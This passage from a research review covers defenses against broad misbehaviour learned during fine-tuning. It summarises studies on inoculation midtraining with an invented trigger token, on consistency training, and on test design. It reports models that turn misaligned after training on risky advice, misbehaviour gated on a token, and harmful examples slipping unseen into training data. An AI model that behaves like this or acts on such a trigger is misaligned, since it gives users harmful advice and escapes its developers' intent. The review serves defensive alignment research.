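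Riché and colleagues also question the usual way of testing defenses, which rewards a model for learning a narrow behavior and penalizes any wider change. This favors methods that block all generalization, but developers often want one trait to generalize and another not to. In one test by Riché and colleagues, for instance, the model should learn to answer in French on every subject without generalizing the bad advice in its training data. A KL penalty performed worst of the existing methods on tests of this kind, though it had been among the best at preventing broad misbehavior in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison. The relevant result depends on whether the developer wants the fine-tuning to have any effect beyond its own subject.

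O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had less success with a related method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a new token and trained a model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave only where the token appears. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token present and tested it without the token. In a 120-billion-parameter model, broad misbehavior fell from 41% to 17%, but ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well. The result did not hold reliably in a smaller and a larger model, and prompts similar to the training prompts still triggered the misbehavior.

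### Training the model to ignore the cue

In **consistency training**, the developer records how the model answers without the cue, then trains it to give the same answers when the cue is present. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this to three models after inoculation prompting. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero when the original instruction was present and stayed near zero when it was absent. The training also helped against paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction. Each measurement used only 40 answers per model and data set, so even if none were misaligned, the true rate could be up to about 7%.

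Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. If it doesn't, the training can reinforce the misbehavior, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge. Consistency training also assumes that the developer knows at least roughly what the cue is. After inoculation prompting, the developer knows the cue because they wrote the instruction. But when harmful examples have slipped unnoticed into a large training set, the developer doesn't know which feature of them the model has learned to respond to, and so has no cue to train against.
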